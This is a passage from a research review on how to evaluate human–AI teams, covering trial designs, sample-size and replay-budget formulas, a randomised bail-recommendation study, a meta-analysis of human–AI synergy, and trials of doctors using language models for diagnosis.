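In a between-subjects design, researchers randomly give the AI's advice to some participants and withhold it from the rest. Nobody sees a case twice, so memory cannot distort the result. But participants differ in skill, and with only a dozen radiologists in each group, most of the better ones may end up in the same group by chance. The design therefore needs many participants, and specialists are hard to recruit in large numbers.

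In a crossover design, every participant works both with and without advice, so differences in skill largely cancel out. But one condition can affect the other. A radiologist may remember an image, get better with practice, or tire. The two-week gap in Reverberi and colleagues' endoscopy study weakens memory but does not remove the effect of practice. Since the AI's diagnosis came only in the second session, any improvement from practice would have been counted as a benefit of the AI.

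Researchers can avoid this by varying the order and the cases. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 45 participants four programming tasks, two with an AI assistant and two without. They varied the order and used each problem equally often in both conditions across the group. No participant solved the same problem twice, so none could reuse a remembered solution. However, each person's scores with and without AI came from different problems, so only the average over many people is a fair comparison.

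In a judge-first design, the participant commits to an answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Researchers can record all eight of Campagner and colleagues' reliance patterns in one sitting. Participants answer first because people cannot give an independent judgement once they have seen the advice. In the experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged legal cases from testimonies, either before or after they saw an AI's assessment. When the assessment was wrong, the judgements people made before seeing it were closer to what the testimonies indicated than those made afterwards.

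Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may introduce its own bias, because people may then defend their answer. The knee radiologists, who judged first, adopted far less of the right advice than the endoscopists, who had given their unaided judgement weeks earlier, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the design. Still, a judge-first study may be a poor guide to results at a hospital that plans to show the program's answer beside the image from the start. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports three face-matching experiments that deliberately varied such design features. They followed earlier studies in which people with AI help never did better than the AI alone.

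### What participants need to know

Researchers have concluded from many experiments that people relied on an AI too much or too little. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) objects that participants often lack the information that even an ideal reasoner would need to identify the best answer. If so, their mistakes are not evidence that they reasoned badly.

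The main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of a model that predicts delays. Participants learn that the model is 80% accurate, and they lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that runs late or avoid one that doesn't. They also see the model's "confidence" in each prediction, but the instructions don't make clear what this is the probability of, and nobody tells them how common delays are.

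A simplified version without the confidence figures shows why the missing base rate matters. Suppose the model flags 80% of late flights and clears 80% of punctual ones. If 50 flights in 100 run late, it gives 50 warnings, of which 40 are right. If only 10 in 100 run late, it gives 26 warnings, of which 8 are right. A participant should heed a warning in the first case and ignore it in the second, but she can't know which case she is in. Counting how often she follows a wrong warning therefore partly measures her luck in guessing the base rate.

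Hullman and colleagues therefore want researchers to tell participants what they can choose, what can happen, how each combination of choice and outcome is scored, and enough about the probabilities to work out the best choice. Researchers should also evaluate the answers by the same rule they used to pay participants. If they pay a radiologist for every correct diagnosis but then count a missed fracture as ten times worse than a false alarm, they are evaluating her on a different task from the one they paid her to do. The benchmark should be the best score attainable with the information participants were given, which is usually below 100%.

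When participants do have this information, researchers can look for the cause of a shortfall. A participant may start with a wrong estimate of how common delays are, misread the display, combine the estimate and the display incorrectly, or choose the wrong action given what she believes.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, three did so in some conditions, and four reported too little detail to tell. Only seven of the 39 used the same scoring rule for payment and analysis.

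The objection is narrower than it may seem from these numbers. If researchers assign the advice at random and accuracy rises, they can still conclude that the advice raised it, whatever the participants knew. The objection therefore undermines explanations of why a team did badly, but not the evidence for augmentation or synergy. Hullman and colleagues argue that if an experiment relies on a radiologist's own knowledge of how common fractures are, it also tests whether her experience matches the researchers' data. If a fifth of the wrists in her clinic are broken but half of those in the study are, her accurate knowledge of the clinic will lower her score.

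### How many cases are enough

The number of cases depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, give a formula for how many tasks are enough to show that a team beats both the person and the AI:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / gain²

The gain is the team's average advantage over either the human alone or the AI alone, and σ is the standard deviation of that advantage from task to task. Researchers calculate n for both comparisons and use the larger value. The two z values come from the normal distribution. Accepting a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a winner gives z₁ = 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage in both comparisons, researchers use z₂ = 1.282, the value for 90%, because if each comparison succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed at least 80% of the time.

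Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of tasks required. With σ = 0.3, the numerator is (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.09 ≈ 0.771, so detecting a gain of 0.05 takes 0.771 / 0.0025, or about 310 tasks, and detecting a gain of 0.02 takes 0.771 / 0.0004, or about 1,930.

Right-or-wrong scoring usually needs more tasks. In the knee-scan data, either the final decision or the AI was right, but not both, in 452 of 1,548 decisions, which makes σ about 0.54. At that value, detecting a gain of five percentage points takes about 1,000 tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. The knee radiologists all read the same scans, and a scan that is hard for one is usually hard for the others, so their readings carry less information than readings of the same number of separate scans would.

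For novel claims about AI's effects, the trial guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Lowering the false-positive risk in the formula from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of tasks needed from 310 to about 540. By comparison, the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants.

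### Trials of models that change

Unlike a drug, a language model may change during a trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees was preparing a cybersecurity study when the provider updated a publicly available model without changing its name. The new version refused requests far more often, and the earlier one was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at the same point in their work, the trial still gives a valid average for a changing product. But if some participants finish before the update and others after it, they have received different treatments. The risk grows with the length of the study, so researchers need the provider to guarantee a fixed version, but few researchers can insist on this.

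Control groups are hard to keep away from AI because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. A patient in the control arm of a drug trial, by contrast, probably cannot obtain the drug. Participants who use AI may also share what they learn from it with people they know in the control group. The interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two groups, and an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data. These measures work best in short laboratory sessions, which are the least like ordinary work.

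*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* deals with many of the same problems. It groups its requirements under five questions:

- Does the outcome measure the ability of interest?
- Did the AI cause the difference?
- To which people, tasks and settings does the result extend?
- Is the statistical evidence strong enough?
- Can outsiders check and repeat the work?

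It also gives a template for stating a result, which includes the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison group and the period. A claim such as "AI improves diagnosis" omits most of these details.

According to the document itself, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. Small teams may also struggle to meet all 33. The guidelines concern how AI access affects human performance, so a trial could satisfy them and show that access improves performance, yet never measure how the AI performs alone.

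### Evaluating a team already at work

Once a hospital has its radiologists use the program on every image, it sees only the team's results. It no longer observes what the radiologist or the program would have done alone. It can find out by replaying some cases, giving an image to a radiologist without the program or running the program by itself, but every replay costs money or expert time. Khosravi and Huo's method, TEAM-DESIGN, chooses which replays to buy with a fixed budget. It has six steps:

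1. **Define two gains.** One is the team's average score minus the person's, and the other is the team's average score minus the AI's. The team is worth keeping only if both exceed a chosen minimum, which may be zero.
2. **Run a pilot.** On a small, separate set of tasks, the team, the person and the AI all produce an answer. The pilot gives rough estimates of the two gains and shows for which kinds of task the missing scores are hard to predict.
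3. **Set replay probabilities.** Each task receives one probability for a person-only replay and another for an AI-only replay.
4. **Draw the replays at random.** A task may get both replays, one or neither, and the evaluators record the probabilities they used.
5. **Estimate the gains.** Where no replay took place, a prediction from the pilot stands in for the missing score. Where one did, the observed error of that prediction corrects the estimate.
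6. **Decide.** The team passes only if the lower 95% confidence limit of each gain is above its minimum.

The probabilities in step 3 follow a square-root rule:

q = √( λ × s / (η × d² × c) )

Here s is the expected squared error in predicting the missing score, c is the cost of the replay, and d is the distance between the pilot's estimate of the gain and the required minimum. The weight λ shifts effort towards the comparison that needs more evidence, and η adjusts all the probabilities so that the expected spending matches the budget. Other things being equal, a replay that costs four times as much is half as likely, and halving the distance to the minimum doubles the probability. A floor keeps every probability above zero, and none can exceed 1.

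An example shows why the correction in step 5 works. Suppose the team scores 0.9 on a task, the prediction from the pilot is 0.7 for the person alone, and the person's true score alone is 0.6. The true gain is then 0.3. If the replay probability is 0.2, there is no replay four times out of five, and the estimated gain is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The other time, a replay shows that the prediction was 0.1 too high. Evaluators divide this error by 0.2, because they see it only a fifth of the time, and the estimate becomes 0.2 + 0.1/0.2 = 0.7. The average estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.3, which equals the true gain. Poor predictions therefore make the estimate noisier but do not bias it.

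Khosravi and Huo compared the method with two others in simulations. Neyman allocation, a standard rule, assigns more replays where outcomes are uncertain and fewer where replays are expensive, but doesn't account for how close each gain is to its minimum. Uniform replay spreads the effort evenly. The table gives the share of 20,000 simulated evaluations in which the team was declared better than both alternatives.

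| Simulated situation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman allocation | Uniform replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison much harder than the other | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Both comparisons equally hard | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| One kind of replay five times as expensive | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| Team does not beat both, so any such finding is false | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

When the team really was better and one comparison was much harder than the other, TEAM-DESIGN reached the correct finding 12 percentage points more often than the standard rule. When the two comparisons were equally hard, it did worse than the standard rule, because there was no imbalance to exploit and errors in the pilot led it to misallocate replays.

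They also tested the method on data from a real chest X-ray study. In the original data, as in all six clinical settings they reanalysed, the AI alone did better than clinicians with AI, so they shifted the average scores to make the decision close. With a fifth of the full replay budget, the method's typical error in the harder comparison was 0.0104, compared with 0.0157 for Neyman allocation. The gain was only about 0.010, too small for even the better method to settle the comparison with that budget.

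A hospital would also need resources for the pilot, which the replay budget doesn't cover. It would often need a different radiologist for a person-only replay, because whoever does the replay must not have seen the program's answer to that image.

### When the decision hides the outcome

A radiologist can reread an X-ray, but no one can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decisions determine which outcomes are visible. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data collected under the system it is supposed to improve.

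Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed a method that avoids part of the problem and applied it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the recommendation. Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

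| Judge's decision | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the PSA: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Without seeing the PSA: cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| After seeing the PSA: signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| After seeing the PSA: cash bail | 70 | 173 |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%. The judge demanded cash bail about equally often, in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it.

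A decision counts as wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then offends or misses court, or demands bail from someone who would have done neither. Only the first kind of mistake is visible. Random assignment still allows the two arms to be compared, because it gives both about the same share of people who would neither offend nor miss court on a signature bond. If more of these people are released on a signature bond in one arm, fewer of them face unnecessary bail there.

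Suppose each arm has 1,000 cases. Without the PSA, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 150 offend and 600 do not. With it, the judge releases 740, of whom 130 offend and 610 do not. Wrongful releases have fallen by 20, and unnecessary bail has fallen by 10 because 10 more people who do not offend are free. The PSA has therefore prevented 30 mistakes per 1,000 cases, even though nobody knows how many unnecessary bail decisions were made in either arm.

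The same data can be used to compare the PSA alone with the judge, although the PSA never decided a case. Cases in which the two agree don't affect the difference in their error rates, because both are right or both are wrong. Among the cases in which the judge did not see the PSA, 195 people received a signature bond against the PSA's recommendation, and their later conduct shows who was right. Another 89 people would have been released by the PSA but were not released by the judge, so how they would have behaved is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues obtain a range for the difference in error rates by assuming first that all 89 would have offended, then that none would. Data from the other arm of the trial help to narrow this range.

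They found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions from the PSA. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's own decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. They varied the harm of an unnecessary bail decision from a hundredth to a hundred times that of a wrongful release, and the evidence never favoured the PSA alone over the judge. Showing the recommendation only in the highest-risk cases would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and it too was harsher than the judge. They tested only this one older model with a single prompt, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

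The method assumes that defendants do not know whether the judge saw the PSA, since knowing might change their behaviour. It also assumes that one case does not affect another, yet a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases might learn how it scores defendants and apply that to the rest. The definition of a mistake is debatable too. If someone would offend whether or not the judge demands bail, demanding it counts as correct even though it does not prevent the offence. The interim data also cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial. Still, the result fits with other research. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on AI in criminal courts and concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

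### Benchmarks for teams

Trials take months, but AI developers want to compare models in hours, so they use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a model usually attempts alone. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) argues for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve the tasks together. The main reason is that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so testing models alone encourages systems that replace people. Team evaluations would also test qualities such as helpfulness directly. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case and adds that the most accurate AI is not always the best partner, since people may find it harder to predict when it will fail.

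The claim about developers' incentives is plausible but hard to test. The practical argument does not depend on it, because a hospital choosing a program for its radiologists needs to know how well they work with the program.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the same proposal, describes a team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the amount of computing and L is the minutes of human time. The person's performance alone is f(0, L), and the AI's alone is f(K, 0). With this formula, an evaluator can ask how much one more minute of a radiologist's attention would add to the team's performance, which a single accuracy figure cannot show. The Lab's centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

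Luo and colleagues' CentaurEval applies the idea to programming. An AI coding agent working alone solved 0.67% of the tasks (3 of 450). The 45 participants solved 18.89% without AI (17 of 90) and 31.11% with it (28 of 90). This is clear synergy, but Luo and colleagues built the tasks to require both partners. They accepted a type of task only if a standard AI model solved at most 5% of trial versions and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. The near-zero score for the AI alone therefore follows from how they selected the tasks. They also added tedious work and unfamiliar programming tools to slow down anyone working without AI.

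The improvement from 18.89% to 31.11% is more informative, because Luo and colleagues did not screen the tasks for it in the same way. Its p-value of 0.007 is below the usual threshold but slightly above the 0.005 that the trial guidelines set for novel claims. CentaurEval shows that a team can beat both partners on some tasks, but not how common such tasks are. Such tasks may no longer exist, because the models date from July 2025 and, as Luo and colleagues note, a better coding agent may solve alone what once needed a person.

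Keeping such a benchmark current means recruiting new participants for every new model. Having an AI play the human user is one way to save money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing models alone for basic screening, using simulated users to try out designs quickly, and bringing in real participants before deployment. They reject simulated users as a replacement for real ones because current simulations probably understate people's biases, fatigue, emotions and variety. This is a serious weakness in a study of reliance, since a simulated radiologist who never tires may catch errors that a real one would miss at the end of a night shift.

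## Do people with AI advice beat the better of the two alone?

On average, people with AI advice do not beat the better of the two alone. The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together. The papers describe 106 experiments, many with several conditions or measures, which yielded 370 comparisons.

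Because the experiments scored performance differently, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every comparison to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.2 is a difference of two percentage points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

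On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The figure of 0.64 may be too high, because statistical tests suggested that experiments showing a gain over people alone were more likely to be published. The same tests found no such bias in the comparison with the better of the two.

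Individual results varied widely around these averages. The team outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured decision accuracy.

### Which partner was stronger

| Comparisons | Number | Team against the better of the two (g) | Team against the person alone (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
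| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI's advice explained | 142 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| Advice not explained | 228 | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| Confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 | 0.66 |

(In the first row both columns use the same baseline, and the small difference between them comes from the statistical model.)

In the first two rows, teams did better than the person alone when the person was the stronger partner, but much worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The average of those two figures, weighted by the number of comparisons, is about −0.21, close to the overall −0.23. If researchers had chosen tasks so that each partner was stronger half the time, the average would have been about −0.04. The overall result therefore depends heavily on which tasks were in the sample.

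Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. They point to an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. People scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the team scored 69%, which is lower than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and the team scored 90%, higher than either the people or the AI alone.

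A rough calculation supports the suggestion. It assumes that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that people never abandon an answer they share with it. On the hotel reviews, exactly one of the two would be right in about 48% of cases. To score 69% overall, the team must have picked the right answer in about 60% of those cases, whereas always following the AI would have been right in 69% of them. On the birds, exactly one would be right in about 36% of cases, and the team must have picked correctly in about 86% of those, compared with 61% for always going with the person's answer. So people judging birds were more accurate to begin with, and they also chose better between their own answer and the AI's.

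Explanations of the AI's advice and displays of its confidence made no significant difference, although researchers have put a lot of work into both. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend studying other things, such as how to divide the work between people and AI.

Human-AI teams did significantly better on creation tasks, in which people write or draw something, than on decision tasks. Even on creation tasks, though, their average gain over the better of the two alone was uncertain (−0.09 to 0.48). The proposed reason for the difference is that creative work includes routine parts that the AI can take over. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

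The AI systems in this sample are old. In 107 comparisons, researchers used "shallow" models, which are simpler than the deep neural networks behind today's systems, and in another 65 they only simulated an AI. Hardly any studies involved modern language models. Results improved from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, though the 2023 figure is compatible with zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may have become better at designing studies that bring out synergy.

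### Did people have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that these experiments make teams look worse than they could be. They reviewed the same 74 papers and recorded what participants had a chance to learn. In a typical study, people worked through 30 cases in a single session, without practice or outcome feedback (being told the right answer after each case). Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback.

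Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without it. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, which are the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| | Without outcome feedback (g) | With outcome feedback (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies that explained the AI's advice | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

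They think an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether it was good. Suppose the wrist program highlights the growth plate in a child's X-ray and reports a fracture. A radiologist who later learns that the wrist was fine can discount similar highlights in future. If she never finds out, the highlight may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 0.30 comes from 24 comparisons in at most ten papers, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. When Berger and colleagues added each of Vaccaro and colleagues' factors to the analysis in turn, the direction of the effect stayed the same. But they say that the results are correlational and that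 only experiments can settle the question.

In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants learned to side with a more accurate AI when they had informative signals to learn from. This brings a team's score closer to the AI's, but to exceed it, people would also have to learn which cases the AI gets wrong.

As Berger and colleagues note, learning is harder when feedback is late or unreliable, as it is in many high-stakes decisions. A hospital could avoid this problem by training its radiologists on old images whose diagnoses it already knows.

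### X-rays and skin lesions

Clinicians reading medical images show the same pattern. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 readings from two studies, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma, in which clinicians judged cases with and without AI. They scored each stated probability as 1 minus its Brier score, so higher is better. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the AI's lead over unaided clinicians disappeared when clinicians had AI assistance.

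| Setting | Readings | Gain over clinician alone | Shortfall against AI alone | Share of the AI's lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | 0.0056 | 0.0175 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | 0.0024 | 0.0143 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | 0.0185 | 0.0246 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | 0.0106 | 0.0157 | 40% |
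| Melanoma, AI advice | 1,508 | 0.0836 | 0.0206 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI advice with explanations | 1,508 | 0.0713 | 0.0328 | 68% |

Assisted clinicians did better than clinicians alone in all six settings and worse than the AI alone in all six. Two of the gains, both for chest X-rays with a patient history, could be due to chance because they are small. The shortfalls against the AI are less likely to be, since five are more than twice their standard error and the sixth is 1.9 times. The six settings come from only two studies, so they are not six independent results.

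The melanoma result is the more encouraging one for clinicians, because AI advice closed most of the large gap between their performance and the AI's. But clinicians with advice still did worse than the AI alone, as did doctors in the four clinical datasets discussed earlier in which the AI outperformed them.

### Doctors with language models

A language model can discuss a whole case, so it might be a more useful adviser than a program that gives only a label or a probability. Researchers have mostly tested this with vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient. Five randomised trials also report how the model performed alone.

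The first trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, doctors diagnosed case vignettes using conventional resources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the vignettes and scoring with a more structured set-up. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, then list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and comment on each diagnosis.

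In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, though OpenAI has since released stronger ones. Ninety-seven participants, most of them kidney specialists, worked on difficult cases that included images.

The other two trials were in rheumatology, the field of joint and autoimmune diseases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave medical students GPT-4o. Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested a language model called Prof. Valmed, which European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis, in a trial reported in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

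| Trial | AI | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 2 points higher | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4, structured | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Roemer and colleagues | GPT-4o | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| Knitza and colleagues | Prof. Valmed | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Scores are comparable only within a row, except between the first two trials, which used the same scale. Both graded the doctors' reasoning in points (Goh and colleagues' 74% and 92% are medians). The kidney trial counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three, while the rheumatology trials counted only the first choice.

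GPT-4 gave the doctors in the first trial no clear benefit, since the two-point difference could be chance (−4 to 8). In the second trial, which used the structured version, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%. GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials, so the improvement probably came from how doctors worked with it, although this compares two separate trials. The teams still scored slightly below the AI alone, but that difference could be chance.

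The structured set-up limited how much the AI's second opinion could add, because the AI saw the doctors' answers when they went first. It was supposed to analyse each case independently, but in a sample of these cases, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

The AI tool Prof. Valmed made doctors faster but not more accurate. The 82 participants, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, averaged 94 seconds per case with it and 206 without. Doctors who used the tool were right in 22% of cases before consulting it and 33% afterwards, but a control group using their usual sources did just as well. A before-and-after comparison alone would therefore have overstated the benefit. The tool's users were also overconfident, giving their diagnoses an average probability of 57%. These results come from only three cases.

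*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled more studies, 15 in total with 498 physicians, and confirmed a modest gain over unaided doctors (g = 0.20, 0.12 to 0.29). This augmentation effect is much smaller than the 0.64 in Vaccaro and colleagues' sample.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set stricter conditions for including studies, and ten peer-reviewed studies met them. Only two of these could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy, and the result was too imprecise to be useful. Two others, or the same two scored differently, gave a gain of 4.9 points on combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, but a new study's result would probably fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. Using a language model did not save time overall. In studies that tested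 doctors alone, the model alone and the two together, doctors with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

### Why a stronger AI is harder to beat

The students in Roemer and colleagues' trial are the exception. With GPT-4o's advice, they did better than the model alone, even though the model did far better than students without advice. GPT-4o was right in 73 of 102 decisions. The published figures imply that the students with advice reached the right diagnosis in 14 of the 29 decisions where the model was wrong, and a wrong one in 8 of the 73 where it was right, giving them 79 correct diagnoses.

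In general, if the AI's accuracy is a, the person catches a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its right answers, then:

team accuracy = a + c × (1 − a) − s × a

The team outperforms the AI alone only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. If the AI is 80% accurate, c must be more than four times s. If it is 95% accurate, c must be more than 19 times s.

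The students caught about half of the model's errors and changed about a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones. The table shows what would happen if those rates stayed the same while the AI improved.

| AI's right answers in 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Team's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 150 | 70 | 780 |
| 800 | 100 | 80 | 820 |
| 900 | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| 950 | 25 | 95 | 880 |
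| 990 | 5 | 99 | 896 |

The team improves in every row, but it starts to do worse than the AI alone somewhere between 800 and 900. When the AI is better, people have fewer of its errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly overrule. People might overrule a better AI less often, which would help, but its remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

The students' success also depends heavily on one case. Of the model's 29 errors, 28 came from a vignette about a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, for which it usually suggested the juvenile form of the disease. Seeing this advice reduced the share of students with the right answer from 73.5% to 52.9%. They still outperformed the model on this case because it did so badly. With a different third case, there might have been no synergy.

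In the kidney trial, doctors advised by GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5 alone, even though they almost never gave up a right answer because of wrong advice. Their first answer was wrong in 178 cases where GPT-5 was right, and they corrected it in 85 of these and stayed wrong in 93. Only 69 of their first answers were right, and they abandoned one of those after a wrong suggestion. So they kept a right answer against wrong advice in at most 68 cases, too few to offset the 93 where they stayed wrong despite right advice. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that the team's performance may be limited more by the doctor's ability to recognise a correct suggestion than by the model's accuracy.

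This problem will grow if models keep improving faster than doctors do. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports a study in *Science* in which a language model outperformed both physicians and older models on several measures of clinical reasoning. The study's co-author Peter Brodeur said the researchers were not suggesting that AI is ready to replace physicians, and called for trials in practice.

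People may still be able to improve on a strong AI if the two make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 vignettes. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because their different errors cancelled out. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* explains that the researchers simulated these groups by combining separate answers, so no doctor had to decide whether to accept the AI's advice. This suggests that doctors often know things that could improve the AI's answer, but that much of the benefit is lost when one person has to weigh the two. Nobody has to do that if a fixed rule combines the answers, or if each case goes to whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

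### What vignettes and stored images leave out

In a vignette study, even the AI working alone relies on human work, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, decided which findings matter and written them down. Bentegeac and colleagues note that their vignettes offered selected information about a single diagnosis, while real records are fragmented and full of irrelevant detail. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in a BMJ journal, compares such studies to licensing examinations, which test reasoning in isolation from the rest of a doctor's work.

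Vignettes also remove one of the doctor's main advantages. The doctor and the model read the same text, so the doctor can't know a decisive fact about the patient that the model lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. In a clinic, a doctor might notice that a patient is struggling to breathe or hiding how much he drinks. Studies that exclude such facts may underestimate how often a doctor can correct the AI.

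The AI's lead may shrink in more realistic conditions. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, in which the models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons. The models outperformed people less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those models were presumably weaker than today's, so the 33% figure is probably out of date, but the effect of realism may still hold.

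Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested AI advice in conditions closer to a real consultation. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and had to decide what to ask. In some, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses and questions. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

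In that comparison, language models played the patients, and the doctors could not order laboratory tests or look anything up, so the 12-point gain is over doctors with fewer resources than usual. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that a person may be worth keeping alongside a more accurate AI if they prevent rare but disastrous mistakes. A trial with three vignettes is far too small to show whether they do. These studies also cannot show whether a more accurate diagnosis would have improved a patient's health, because no one is treated based on a vignette or a stored X-ray.

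## Do the gains hold up on real patients and clients?

The gains hold up only in part. In live services, AI advice has often improved professionals' decisions, but few studies show that the people affected ended up better off. Better decisions do not always improve outcomes. Diagnosing a cold more accurately does little for a patient who would have recovered anyway, and finding an extra cancer on a scan helps only if earlier treatment changes the course of the disease.

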